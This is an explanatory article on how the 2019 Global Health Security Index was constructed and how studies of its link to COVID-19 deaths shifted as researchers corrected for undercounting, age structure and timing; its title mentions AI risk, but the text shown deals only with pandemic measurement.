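# How pandemic preparedness scores and loss estimates fared against COVID-19, and what follows for measuring AI risk

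## The 2019 Global Health Security Index and how it scored countries

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of infectious disease. It has had two editions, in 2019 and 2021, each covering 195 countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced the first on 24 October 2019 in a press release titled *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*. About two months later, doctors in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, and by the spring of 2020 COVID-19 had reached most of the countries in the index.

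The pandemic made it possible to test the scores. They were already public when the virus appeared, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit what followed, and the same disease then struck nearly all the scored countries within a short time. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes the pandemic as the first real-life global test of the scores. The result has depended on when researchers counted the dead. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between score and death rate changed sign between the early pandemic and July 2021.

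Such a test compares an ex ante measure with an ex post estimate. An ex ante measure is a figure for a risk, or for readiness to meet it, produced before the event. Examples are the 2019 GHS Index and an insurer's estimate of what next year's storms will cost. An ex post estimate is a figure for the loss, produced during or after the event, and it is still an estimate because nobody has a complete count even afterwards.

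The loss of life from COVID-19 is measured in two ways. Reported deaths are those that a country's authorities attributed to COVID-19 and published, so the number depends on how many people the country tested, how its doctors filled in death certificates and how much its government chose to disclose. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. Suppose a country expects 100,000 deaths in a year, based on earlier years, and registers 112,000. Its excess mortality is 12,000, even if its authorities reported only 5,000 COVID-19 deaths. The other 7,000 may include people who died of the virus without a diagnosis and people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. Calculating excess mortality requires no diagnoses, but it requires a reliable register of deaths and a sound forecast of expected deaths, which many countries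 lack.

A score has predictive validity if it is statistically related to the later outcome it should be relevant to. Whether we should expect the GHS Index to have predictive validity depends on the index's inputs.

### Who produced it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, led the index with the Center for Health Security at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*, collected the data and built the scoring model. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the first edition, lists the Open Philanthropy Project, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation as funders.

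The immediate background to the Index was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2014 and killed at least 10,000 people. The three worst-hit countries, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, lost a combined $2.8 billion of output. Reviewers of the slow international response repeatedly complained that nobody regularly published comparable assessments of which countries could stop an outbreak.

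By 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) was already organising Joint External Evaluations (JEEs), in which outside experts and a country's own officials assess its capacities under the International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on public health risks that cross borders. JEEs are voluntary, and by 24 May 2019 only 83 countries had published one. The GHS Index did not need governments' consent. It covered every state party to the Regulations except the Holy See, which has no health system of its own. It also added three subjects to the JEE's core of prevention, detection and response: the wider health system, compliance with international norms, and the political and social conditions in which a response would have to work.

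A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the index's design. The EIU tested the questions on four countries, revised them, tested them again on ten, and then had nearly 110 researchers and reviewers cover all 195. Most of the research took place between August 2018 and May 2019, with updates until 22 July 2019. The scores therefore rest on evidence gathered until a few months before the pandemic.

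### Categories and questions

The 2019 index has 140 questions, grouped into 85 subindicators, 34 indicators and six categories. The 2021 edition has 171 questions and 37 indicators, according to the GHS Index website, and articles about the 2019 index often give those numbers by mistake.

| Category | Main subjects | Indicators | Weight | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Drug resistance, animal diseases, laboratory security, vaccination | 6 | 16.3% | 34.8 |
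| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, surveillance, epidemiologists | 4 | 19.2% | 41.9 |
| Rapid response | Plans, exercises, public communication, travel restrictions | 7 | 19.2% | 38.4 |
| Health system | Staff, beds, medical stockpiles, access to care | 6 | 16.7% | 26.4 |
| Compliance with international norms | Treaties, reporting, financing, external evaluations | 6 | 15.8% | 48.5 |
| Risk environment | Government effectiveness, public trust, infrastructure, social conditions | 5 | 12.8% | 55.0 |

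Most questions have a yes-or-no answer, with one point for yes and none for no. Examples are whether the country's emergency operations centre holds a drill at least once a year, and whether there is public evidence of at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. A few questions have more than two possible scores. For instance, a country gets two points for a published national plan for epidemics, one if the plan exists but is not public, and zero if there is no evidence of a plan. Other questions take a number from an existing database, such as doctors or hospital beds per 100,000 people. In the risk environment category, many of the answers are the EIU's own ratings of things like the risk of social unrest or the level of confidence in public institutions.

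The producers preferred yes-or-no questions because a second team of researchers would probably arrive at the same answers. However, the answer to such a question can show that a drill took place but little about how well it went. Cameron and colleagues knew that a country could have a capacity without being able to use it, and they wrote several questions about whether countries had exercised their plans. They found that 85% of countries showed no evidence of a biological simulation exercise with the WHO in the past year, and fewer than 5% showed a requirement to test their emergency operations centre annually.

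One group of questions looks odd after 2020, because countries lost points if their governments had restricted travel or trade with another country in the past year over an outbreak there. The questions were based on the International Health Regulations, which aim to control disease without disrupting international traffic. The world average on this indicator was 97.4 in 2019, so it hardly separated one country from another.

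### Reliance on public documents

The index used only public information: laws, published plans, official websites, international databases, news reports and publicly released JEE reports. Before publication, the EIU sent each of the 195 governments the provisional answers for its country and invited corrections, and 16 replied. The EIU changed a score only if the government could point to a public source.

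Cameron and colleagues gave practical reasons for this rule. It spared health officials another round of questionnaires, and it let outsiders check or repeat the work. They also argued that a country is not prepared unless the people who would have to respond, such as nurses and laboratory technicians, can find its plans and know what capacities exist.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index acknowledges the drawbacks of scoring countries on public information. Some governments keep their biosecurity rules secret on purpose, and Israel was difficult to research because of its security concerns. Small and poor states often do not put their laws and plans online. The clearest example is a question on whether the national laboratories can run at least five of the ten core diagnostic tests defined by the WHO. Some countries that very likely could do so received a no because they had not said so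 publicly.

The index may therefore partly measure how good a government is at publishing. Cameron and colleagues compared their scores with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how well governments provide information and services over the internet, and found a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). No other background measure they tried had a higher correlation, and they attributed the result to the use of public sources. The correlation with GDP per head was only 0.44. A more favourable reading is that a state that can run good online services can also run a good laboratory network. The correlation of 0.77 with the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which covers child survival, schooling and health, fits that reading. The two explanations are hard to separate using the scores alone, and both are probably partly true.

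### From answers to a single number

Doctors per 100,000 people and yes-or-no answers do not come on the same scale, so the EIU had to convert them. It used a method that statisticians call min-max normalisation:

normalised score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the 195 countries. If the worst-supplied country had 10 doctors per 100,000 people and the best-supplied had 610, a country with 310 would score 50. For quantities like this one, a score of 100 means the best value any country reached, whether or not that would be enough in a pandemic. Cameron and colleagues warned that a score of 100 does not indicate perfect conditions and that a score of 0 does not indicate a total lack of capacity.

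The next step is a series of weighted sums, from subindicators up to indicators, categories and the overall score. Australia shows how the last sum works. Its category scores, in the order of the table above, were 68.9, 97.3, 65.9, 63.5, 77.0 and 79.4. Multiplying each by its weight and adding up gives

(0.163 × 68.9) + (0.192 × 97.3) + (0.192 × 65.9) + (0.167 × 63.5) + (0.158 × 77.0) + (0.128 × 79.4) = 75.5,

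which is Australia's published score and put it fourth in the world.

The weights came from the judgement of the expert panel, which discussed them at a meeting in April 2019. No data on past epidemics went into them. The producers released the model as a spreadsheet in which users could set their own weights or choose among three ready-made alternatives. The first gives each category the same weight. The second gives each indicator the same weight, which raises rapid response, with its seven indicators, to 21% of the total and cuts detection, with four, to 12%. The third uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that gives more weight to the indicators accounting for most of the variation between countries. Cameron and colleagues advised against using it to rank countries, because an indicator can vary a great deal without being important.

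The choice of weights can change which of two countries scores higher. For example, two invented countries could have identical scores in three categories, while Country A scores higher on detection and response and Country B scores higher on risk environment.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 50 | 50 |
| Detection and reporting | 80 | 60 |
| Rapid response | 70 | 60 |
| Health system | 50 | 50 |
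| Compliance with international norms | 50 | 50 |
| Risk environment | 40 | 75 |
| **Overall, panel's weights** | **58.3** | **57.0** |
| **Overall, equal category weights** | **56.7** | **57.5** |

Country A ranks above country B with the panel's weights but below it with equal weights. The order changes only because the two sets of weights differ in how much a stable and trusted government counts relative to good laboratories and emergency plans.

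The Netherlands, Australia and Canada ranked third to fifth in the 2019 index, with scores of 75.6, 75.5 and 75.3. If their published category scores are averaged with equal weights, all three score between 75.3 and 75.4, too close to rank. The United States stays first, with 83.1 instead of 83.5. Differences of a point or less between neighbouring countries therefore mean very little, but gaps of 20 or 30 points do not come from how the panel weighted the six categories.

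Components also count for less toward the overall score the deeper they sit in the index's structure. Public confidence in government, for example, is one of five parts of an indicator on social and economic resilience. That indicator makes up 19% of the risk environment category, which makes up 12.8% of the total. If the five parts count equally, a country that went from the lowest possible level of public confidence to the highest would add about half a point to its overall score.

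### The scores in October 2019

The world average was 40.2. The table gives the overall score and four of the six category scores for eight countries.

| Rank | Country | Overall | Detection | Response | Health system | Risk environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 83.5 | 98.2 | 79.7 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| 2 | United Kingdom | 77.9 | 87.3 | 91.9 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| 6 | Thailand | 73.2 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 56.4 |
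| 9 | South Korea | 70.2 | 92.1 | 71.5 | 58.7 | 74.1 |
| 35 | New Zealand | 54.0 | 36.7 | 58.1 | 45.2 | 77.2 |
| 50 | Vietnam | 49.1 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 28.3 | 53.4 |
| 51 | China | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 64.4 |
| 195 | Equatorial Guinea | 16.2 | 4.4 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 43.6 |

The United States ranked first in four of the six categories. It came second to the United Kingdom in rapid response and tied for nineteenth in risk environment. Thailand was the only country outside the high-income group to score above 66.7, the threshold for the top tier. New Zealand's middling result was due largely to its low score in detection and reporting, where it ranked 107th, below the world average.

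Cameron and colleagues' main finding was that no country was fully prepared for epidemics or pandemics. The 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. Health systems were the weakest category, with 131 countries in the bottom tier, and fewer than 5% of countries reached the top tier for rapid response. Yet the map in the same report labelled the 13 countries in the top tier "most prepared", with the United States ranked first. Both statements can be true, because a country can be better prepared than others without being fully prepared. But the ranking was easier to remember than this distinction, and researchers later compared the ranking with deaths.

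### A validation on earlier diseases

The first results on whether countries with higher scores had better health were encouraging. In 2020, *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019*, by Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, compared the index with several outside measures. It reported rank correlations, which compare the order of countries on two lists. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no tendency either way.

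The index's rank correlation with the JEE was 0.82. The comparison used the ReadyScore, which condenses a country's JEE into one number from 0 to 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* gives the average ReadyScore as 54 and the highest, Canada's, as 93. The correlation is high, but some of the agreement was built in, because the EIU's researchers used published JEE reports as a source for many of their answers and countries earned points in the norms category for having published one. The comparison also excluded every country without a JEE. It supports the claim that the two instruments measure much the same thing, but it doesn't test whether what they measure saves lives.

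Countries with higher scores on the 2019 index tended to lose fewer people to communicable diseases, with a rank correlation of −0.56. In a regression that allowed for broad differences between countries, each additional 10 points on the index was associated with a 4.8% fall in the proportion of deaths due to communicable diseases. The same researchers later confirmed, in an article for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC), that the data came from before the pandemic.

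There are reasons to be careful with this result too. The communicable diseases that kill the most people in ordinary years, such as tuberculosis and malaria, are mostly familiar ones, and they kill mainly in poor countries with young populations. In a rich country with many old people, heart disease and cancer cause most deaths, so the communicable share is low however good or bad the country's epidemic plans are. The regression will have removed some of this effect, but probably not all of it. The figures also don't show how a country would cope with a new respiratory virus to which nobody is immune.

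Boyd and colleagues also asked whether countries with recent experience of outbreaks, or with foreign help, scored higher. The 26 countries affected by the 2003 SARS epidemic scored 8.2 points higher than similar unaffected countries. The 31 countries that had received American funding under the Global Health Security Agenda, an international programme to build up epidemic defences, scored 6.0 points higher than the countries they were matched with. Such differences would be expected if the index registers real improvements, although countries in these programmes may also score higher partly because they publish more plans and evaluations. The authors concluded that the index showed promise as a guide for action, but cautioned that it left out some factors that matter for health security. The Open Philanthropy Project helped to pay for both the index and this study, and the authors stated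 that their funders had no part in the study's design or analysis.

### What the producers said it was for

In 2019 the index's producers described it as a way to get governments to act, and they deliberately set a high bar. Cameron and colleagues' "theory of change" was that publishing each country's gaps would help leaders find them, create the political will to fill them and show donors where to send money. Repeated editions would then record which countries had made progress. The producers also wanted countries to see how prepared their neighbours were, so they could judge how likely an outbreak was to spread. Security Magazine's *Global Health Security Index Finds Gaps in Preparedness for Epidemics and Pandemics* reported that at the launch Jennifer Nuzzo of Johns Hopkins, one of the project's leaders, listed the intended users as health ministers, international organisations, philanthropists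 and other funders, and academic researchers.

None of these aims involves forecasting how many people would die in a given country. An index can be useful to ministers as a checklist even if it is useless for ranking countries by death rate. But Cameron and colleagues described their questions as a way to assess a country's capability to prevent and mitigate epidemics and pandemics. Other things being equal, a country that is better at mitigating a pandemic should lose fewer people. The producers did not put a number on that expectation, but it follows from their description, and within months of the launch national death counts were available to test it.

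## Comparing the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths

The first researchers to test the index used reported deaths, which public databases updated daily for almost every country. Estimates of excess mortality took longer to appear. The basic method was to correlate the 2019 scores with each country's deaths per million people on a particular day. The result depended on which outcome, countries and date the researchers chose.

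Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor*, credit a score with predictive validity only if its correlation with the outcome is significant. By convention, this means that a correlation at least as strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the score and the outcome were unrelated. The correlation should also be negative, with fewer deaths at higher scores. A clear negative correlation at several dates would count in the index's favour, especially if a country's wealth did not predict deaths equally well. A correlation near zero across many countries would count against it, and a positive one would be worse, unless something else explained why countries with higher scores had more deaths. In a small group of countries, a non-significant result is only weak evidence for or against the index.

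### Studies from the first months

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, published in September 2020, Najmul Haider and colleagues found that countries' COVID-19 deaths per million people had a correlation of 0.31 with their Global Health Security index scores and 0.37 with their JEE scores. Both correlations are fairly weak, and both are in the wrong direction, since countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The article covers deaths up to 11 March and up to 1 July 2020 but does not make clear which date these two figures belong to. The date matters because most countries had not yet reported any deaths on 11 March.

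The same researchers also tested how quickly countries detected the virus, which is closer to what the index set out to measure. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. Countries with higher scores found their first case somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.32 between score and delay), but the delay was much more strongly correlated with the risk of importing the virus, estimated from airline passenger data (−0.61). In a regression that left out Nepal as an outlier, importation risk explained most of the variation in delay and the score added very little. Counting from 31 December 2019, the typical country in the index's top tier took 26 days to find a case, compared with 30 days in the middle tier.

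This comparison can only use the cases that countries found. A country that imported the virus early but missed it would appear to have imported it late, or would not be among the 26 countries at all. On 24 February, Iran had 43 reported cases, while an estimate that Haider and colleagues cite put the true number at about 18,300.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on their results as of 15 May 2020. They averaged each country's ranks for cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and recoveries as a share of cases to produce an overall ranking. New Zealand, Australia and South Korea did best. The United States, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands took the last five places, although all five were in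 the index's top 15. The rank correlation between the index and the overall ranking was −0.41, meaning that countries higher on the index tended to perform worse.

The averaged rank is a questionable measure of outcomes, because testing is a response to an epidemic rather than a result of it, and the recovery data contain obvious errors. The data show more recoveries than cases in New Zealand (124%) and a recovery rate below 0.5% in Norway, which is the main reason Norway ranked 26th overall despite ranking 16th for deaths. These errors do not account for the finding, since ranking the same 36 countries by deaths per million alone gives a correlation of about −0.40 with the index's order.

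Counting deaths up to a calendar date also skews the comparison, because a country whose epidemic began in February had more time to accumulate deaths than one whose epidemic began in April. In a mid-2020 article for Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations, Sawyer Crosby and colleagues instead counted deaths in the 50 days after each country's first death. They also adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores still tended to have higher death rates, and using only the index's rapid response category did not remove the mismatch. Their method compares countries over the same length of time, but it can't account for the extra weeks of warning that countries hit later had received.

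Two other studies are often cited against preparedness scores, though neither compares the GHS Index with deaths. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) examined reported cases in 42 African countries during the first 120 days after each country's first case. At day 90, countries in the index's bottom tier averaged 225 cases per million and those in the middle tier averaged 147. At day 120, the averages were 454 and 379. Neither difference was significant. No country scored above 50, so the study covers only the lower half of the scale. Case counts are also hard to interpret, because countries with better laboratories find more cases.

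Their results for the JEE were mixed. Countries with adequate laboratory systems had fewer cases at day 90 than the others (122 per million against 298), but countries with an adequate overall JEE score had more cases on day 1. Testing 19 technical areas on three dates gave 57 comparisons, and about three of these would be significant by chance alone.

Keim and Lovallo tested a separate American index, the National Health Security Preparedness Index, which rates individual states. They compared its 2019 values with excess deaths per 100,000 people in the 50 states and Puerto Rico from March to August 2020. The overall index was not significantly associated with either a low or a high estimate of excess deaths (p = 0.16 and 0.08), and neither was any of its six parts. This is a useful parallel because the states share a national system for reporting deaths. But Keim and Lovallo noted that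 they had not proved there was no relationship, and six months is a short period in which to look for one.

### How the result changed with the date

Goldschmidt lists six early studies, with data from between March and October 2020, that all found that countries with higher scores did worse. He then repeated the comparison at several dates for the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. (He counts 20 countries but names only 19.) He chose these countries because they are close together, have populations of similar age and keep fairly reliable records. Their scores ranged from 45.6 for Bulgaria to 77.9 for the United Kingdom.

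| Deaths counted up to | Correlation between score and reported deaths per head |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Much of the reversal came from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, which all scored between 45 and 54 on the index. Their death rates were among the lowest in the group in July 2020 and among the highest a year later.

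One likely reason is that the virus reached high-scoring countries earlier. These countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have more international travel and larger concentrations of people. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* identifies an earlier start to the epidemic in such countries as one source of the early positive correlation. A low death rate in the first wave could therefore mean either that a country had controlled the virus or that little of it had arrived.

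Later waves reached the countries that the first had spared. Goldschmidt compares such countries to a castle that looks strong as long as the attacks on it are half-hearted. Each new wave also reduced the share of cumulative deaths that came from the spring of 2020. Vietnam, which early authors praised for doing so well with a middling score, had mostly single-digit daily case counts until April 2021. By that September, after the more contagious delta variant had arrived, it had more than 13,000 cases a day.

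Vaccines are the third possible explanation, but they can explain only part of the change, because the correlation had already fallen from +0.52 to zero when European countries began vaccinating at the end of 2020. Differences in vaccination may well have helped push the correlation below zero during 2021. If so, it is debatable how much credit the index deserves. It includes questions on routine immunisation and on a country's capacity to test and approve new medical products, but its producers did not know in 2019 that vaccines would arrive within a year or which countries would get them first.

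The 2021 figures are weak evidence for the index. With 20 countries, a correlation of −0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8, and the four countries mentioned above strongly influence it. GDP per head also predicted excess mortality in the same countries about as well as the index did (a correlation of −0.71, against −0.69 for the index). Goldschmidt argued that early authors had rushed to publish, but also that a predictive index is hopeless because it would have to predict government decisions years in advance.

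The wider literature is divided. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of them on mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer, and three found no association. One study is counted twice because it found more deaths early in the pandemic and fewer later. The tally is only a rough guide because many of the studies covered the same countries and overlapping months.

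### Milanovic's criticism of composite indices

The early results led some critics to attack the whole practice of ranking countries by composite scores. In early 2021, the economist Branko Milanovic wrote an essay called *Beware of Mashup Indexes*, meaning indexes that combine many different variables without a theory of how to combine them. He compared countries' places in the 2019 ranking with their places in a ranking by COVID-19 deaths and found that the first did not predict the second. CIPS's *COVID-19 Lays Bare the Pseudo-Science of the Index Industry* makes a similar complaint more harshly. It accepts rankings by something like GDP or school enrolment but objects to ranking countries by pandemic preparedness, because so much depends on what the designers include and how they weight it.

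Under the GHS Index's weights, 10 extra points for detection offset a loss of 15 points for risk environment, but nobody has shown that these two changes have even roughly offsetting effects on deaths.

Still, bad weights cannot have been the main problem in 2020. If they had been, some individual categories should have predicted deaths better than the total, but Crosby and colleagues found the same mismatch using the rapid response category alone. The timing of Milanovic's criticism also matters, because he wrote it at about the time when the correlation in Goldschmidt's European countries had disappeared but not yet turned negative. His more general point does not depend on the date. Many indices of governance or corruption also combine expert judgements with assorted data, and events rarely test them the way a pandemic tests preparedness scores.

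### The Independent Panel's conclusion

The most influential assessment came in May 2021 from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international inquiry led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), considered the JEE, the GHS Index and the self-assessments that countries must send to the WHO. It concluded that none of the three sets of rankings had predicted countries' relative performance, and called for "a fundamental reassessment" of how to measure preparedness.

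The Independent Panel thought the measures gave too little weight to political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond quickly and adapt. Its example was the United States, which ranked first overall but scored zero on public confidence in government. That item carries so little weight that the zero had almost no effect on the country's rank. The Panel wanted assessments to cover how a system works under stress, including where coordination and decision-making may break down. It also wanted countries to hold regular drills and correct any weaknesses immediately.

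The Panel's statement about prediction relied on evidence older than its report. The accompanying chart, adapted from an analysis by Crosby and colleagues, plots JEE scores against deaths in the first 50 days, so it describes the first wave. Within about two months of the report's publication, the correlation between GHS Index scores and deaths in Goldschmidt's countries was significantly negative. The Springer Nature Communities post *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* calls the Panel's statement misleading and argues that such analyses address the wrong question.

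Yes-or-no questions about plans and drills are a weak measure of preparedness, whether or not the scores correlate with death rates. That weakness is a stronger reason to test preparedness under stress than the correlations are. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* (2026) still argues for a stronger monitoring system, covering the sources of new outbreaks through to recovery after them.

### What the correlations can establish

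The studies of 2020 show that anyone who had used the 2019 ranking to guess which rich countries would lose the largest share of their people to COVID-19 by that summer would have done worse than chance. The ranking was therefore seriously misleading for a government deciding where to send help or a traveller deciding where to go.

These comparisons do not establish that preparedness was useless or harmful. That would require an estimate of how many people the United States would have lost with worse laboratories and fewer epidemiologists. Comparing the United States with Vietnam does not provide one, because the two countries differed in too many other ways, including when the virus arrived and how old their people were. The favourable European results of 2021 have the same problem, since national wealth may have produced both the high scores and the low death rates.

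Countries that test few people, and so miss many COVID-19 deaths, also tend to have low preparedness scores. This undercounting alone could make well-prepared countries look worse than poorly prepared ones on reported deaths, even if the well-prepared countries lost fewer people. Including more countries or later dates will not correct the problem.

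## Correcting the comparison for undercounting, age, geography and income

### Undercounted deaths

A country's reported COVID-19 deaths equal its true deaths multiplied by the share its authorities count. That share tends to be larger where GHS Index scores are higher, so early correlations, such as the +0.31 that Haider and colleagues found in 2020, reflect both how scores relate to true deaths and how they relate to counting. An example with two invented countries shows how differences in counting can hide the relationship between scores and true deaths.

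| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GHS Index score | 70 | 30 |
| True deaths per million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share counted | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths per million | 900 | 400 |

Country B has twice as many deaths per million people as Country A but reports fewer than half as many. Country A looks worse because the share of its deaths that it counts is 4.5 times Country B's.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for COVID-19 in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They divided each country's reported deaths by its total COVID-19 deaths as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. By the end of 2021, reported deaths were 38.7% of the estimated total worldwide, 74.6% in the high-income region and 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. With GDP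 per head held constant, a 10% higher preparedness score (55 instead of 50, for example) went with a 10.6% higher share of deaths reported.

The effect was largest in lower-middle-income countries, at 25%, and indistinguishable from zero in high-income countries, at 2%. Undercounting therefore can't explain why the scores did so badly among the mostly rich OECD countries that Abbey and colleagues ranked in May 2020. The early arrival of the virus in some of them is a better explanation.

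Ledesma and colleagues then looked at death rates 100 and 300 days into each country's own epidemic, before vaccines were widely available. The table shows how much higher or lower the death rate was for a 10% higher score, again with GDP per head held constant.

| Deaths used | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | +9% |
| Estimated total deaths | −7% | −1% |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% |

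Correcting for undercounting moved the result by about ten percentage points, and correcting for age moved it by almost as much again. The figures in the first two rows are compatible with no relationship. In the last row, the 100-day figure is clearly below zero and the 300-day figure is borderline.

This correction depends on how accurate the estimates of total deaths are. As a check, Ledesma and colleagues compared reported deaths with three estimates of excess mortality. Countries with higher scores had a smaller gap between excess and reported deaths according to IHME's estimates, but not according to those of the WHO or *The Economist*.

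Some evidence doesn't depend on any of the three. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 59 countries with complete monthly death records. They calculated how far deaths in each country exceeded the pre-pandemic trend, then left out the deaths officially attributed to COVID-19. In advanced economies, almost no excess remained. In emerging economies, the remaining excess in 2020 and 2021 was typically about 10% of normal mortality. Jang and colleagues attribute it to disrupted health care and other strains, but undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths would look the same in these data. In either case, reported deaths missed more of the pandemic's toll in the poorer countries.

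### Age

Excess mortality solves the problem of diagnosis but leaves another bias in place. COVID-19 kills old people far more often than young people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. The comparative mortality ratio (CMR) adjusts for this by comparing a country's excess deaths with the number it would have had at a reference country's death rates:

CMR = excess deaths / Σᵢ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

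Here uᵢ is the reference country's COVID-19 death rate in age group i, pᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country being studied, and Σ sums over all age groups. A CMR of 1 means that the country had as many COVID-19 deaths as expected from the reference rates. Researchers use this method because most countries have no reliable figures for COVID-19 deaths by age, and the formula needs only a country's total COVID-19 deaths and the age distribution of its population.

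Suppose the reference country lost 0.5 per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over. The table applies those rates to two invented countries with 10 million people each.

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.6 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.4 million |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 4,000 + 20,000 = 24,000 | 4,800 + 4,000 = 8,800 |
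| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Excess deaths per million | 1,800 | 1,320 |
| **CMR** | **0.75** | **1.5** |

Country C has a higher overall death rate than Country D, but it had 25% fewer deaths than the reference rates imply, while Country D had 50% more.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied the method to 183 countries. They took excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from IHME and used the United States as the reference country. The index's correlation with excess mortality was +0.11 before the adjustment for age, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. Most of the change therefore came from the adjustment for age, as replacing reported deaths with excess deaths was not enough to produce the expected relationship.

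A correlation of −0.39 means that the score accounts for about 15% of the variation in CMRs. After controlling for GDP per head, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a CMR 0.21 lower. On that estimate, a country scoring 20 points higher than another with similar income would have a CMR about 0.84 lower. This is a large difference, since the population-weighted world average was 1.79.

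Of the six categories, risk environment had by far the strongest correlation with the CMR (−0.59), and the health system category had no clear association once income was controlled. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set a strict threshold of p < 0.0009 to guard against chance findings. When they controlled for income, risk environment was the only category to meet that threshold, and the overall score narrowly missed it (p = 0.0015). Arguably, the overall score was the main hypothesis and should not have to meet such a strict test. But the researchers also conclude that prevention, detection and response capacities are each associated with fewer deaths, and the evidence for those separate claims is weaker.

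Using any of the other 21 countries with suitable data as the reference gave nearly identical CMRs. However, all of these countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, so nobody could test how an African or South Asian reference country would change the results. This could matter because there is some evidence that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reaches a similar conclusion using other methods, including machine learning and a severity measure derived from an epidemic model. It attributes the early positive correlation largely to misclassified COVID-19 deaths, older populations and the earlier start of the epidemic in high-scoring countries.

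Ledesma and colleagues had a stake in the index. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which led the index, and two for the Gates Foundation, which helped to pay for it. Jennifer Nuzzo, one of the index's original leaders, was the senior author. The authors declared no competing interests. But they did report in the abstract the result most damaging to their conclusion, which concerns estimates of excess deaths.

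### Later scores and modelled deaths

The main analysis in the 2023 article used the 2021 edition of the index, which the EIU compiled during the pandemic. A government that was handling COVID-19 well might have gained points by writing new plans or opening new laboratories, so the scores could partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict. Ledesma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 2019 scores and got nearly identical results.

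The choice of mortality estimates mattered much more. The table shows the change in CMR for each additional 5 points on the index, after controlling for income.

| Source of excess deaths | Change in CMR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | +0.07 | −0.05 to +0.12 |
| *The Economist* | +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.08 |

With the WHO's or *The Economist*'s figures, the relationship disappears. Only the risk environment category still went with lower mortality.

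The three sets of estimates differ most where there are the fewest data. Almost no country in sub-Saharan Africa, and few in Asia, had records good enough to calculate excess deaths directly, so all three groups of modellers had to predict them from other characteristics of each country. In countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Using IHME's estimates instead of the WHO's for these countries therefore shifts any correlation between score and mortality in the negative direction.

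Ledesma and colleagues think IHME's estimates are probably closer to the truth than the WHO's or *The Economist*'s. They found CMRs based on the other two sets of estimates were moderately correlated with reported deaths, while those based on IHME's were not. If the WHO and *Economist* models rely on reported deaths, some of the undercounting may have carried over into their estimates. A post-mortem study in Zambia, which tested bodies for the virus, found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the authorities had reported.

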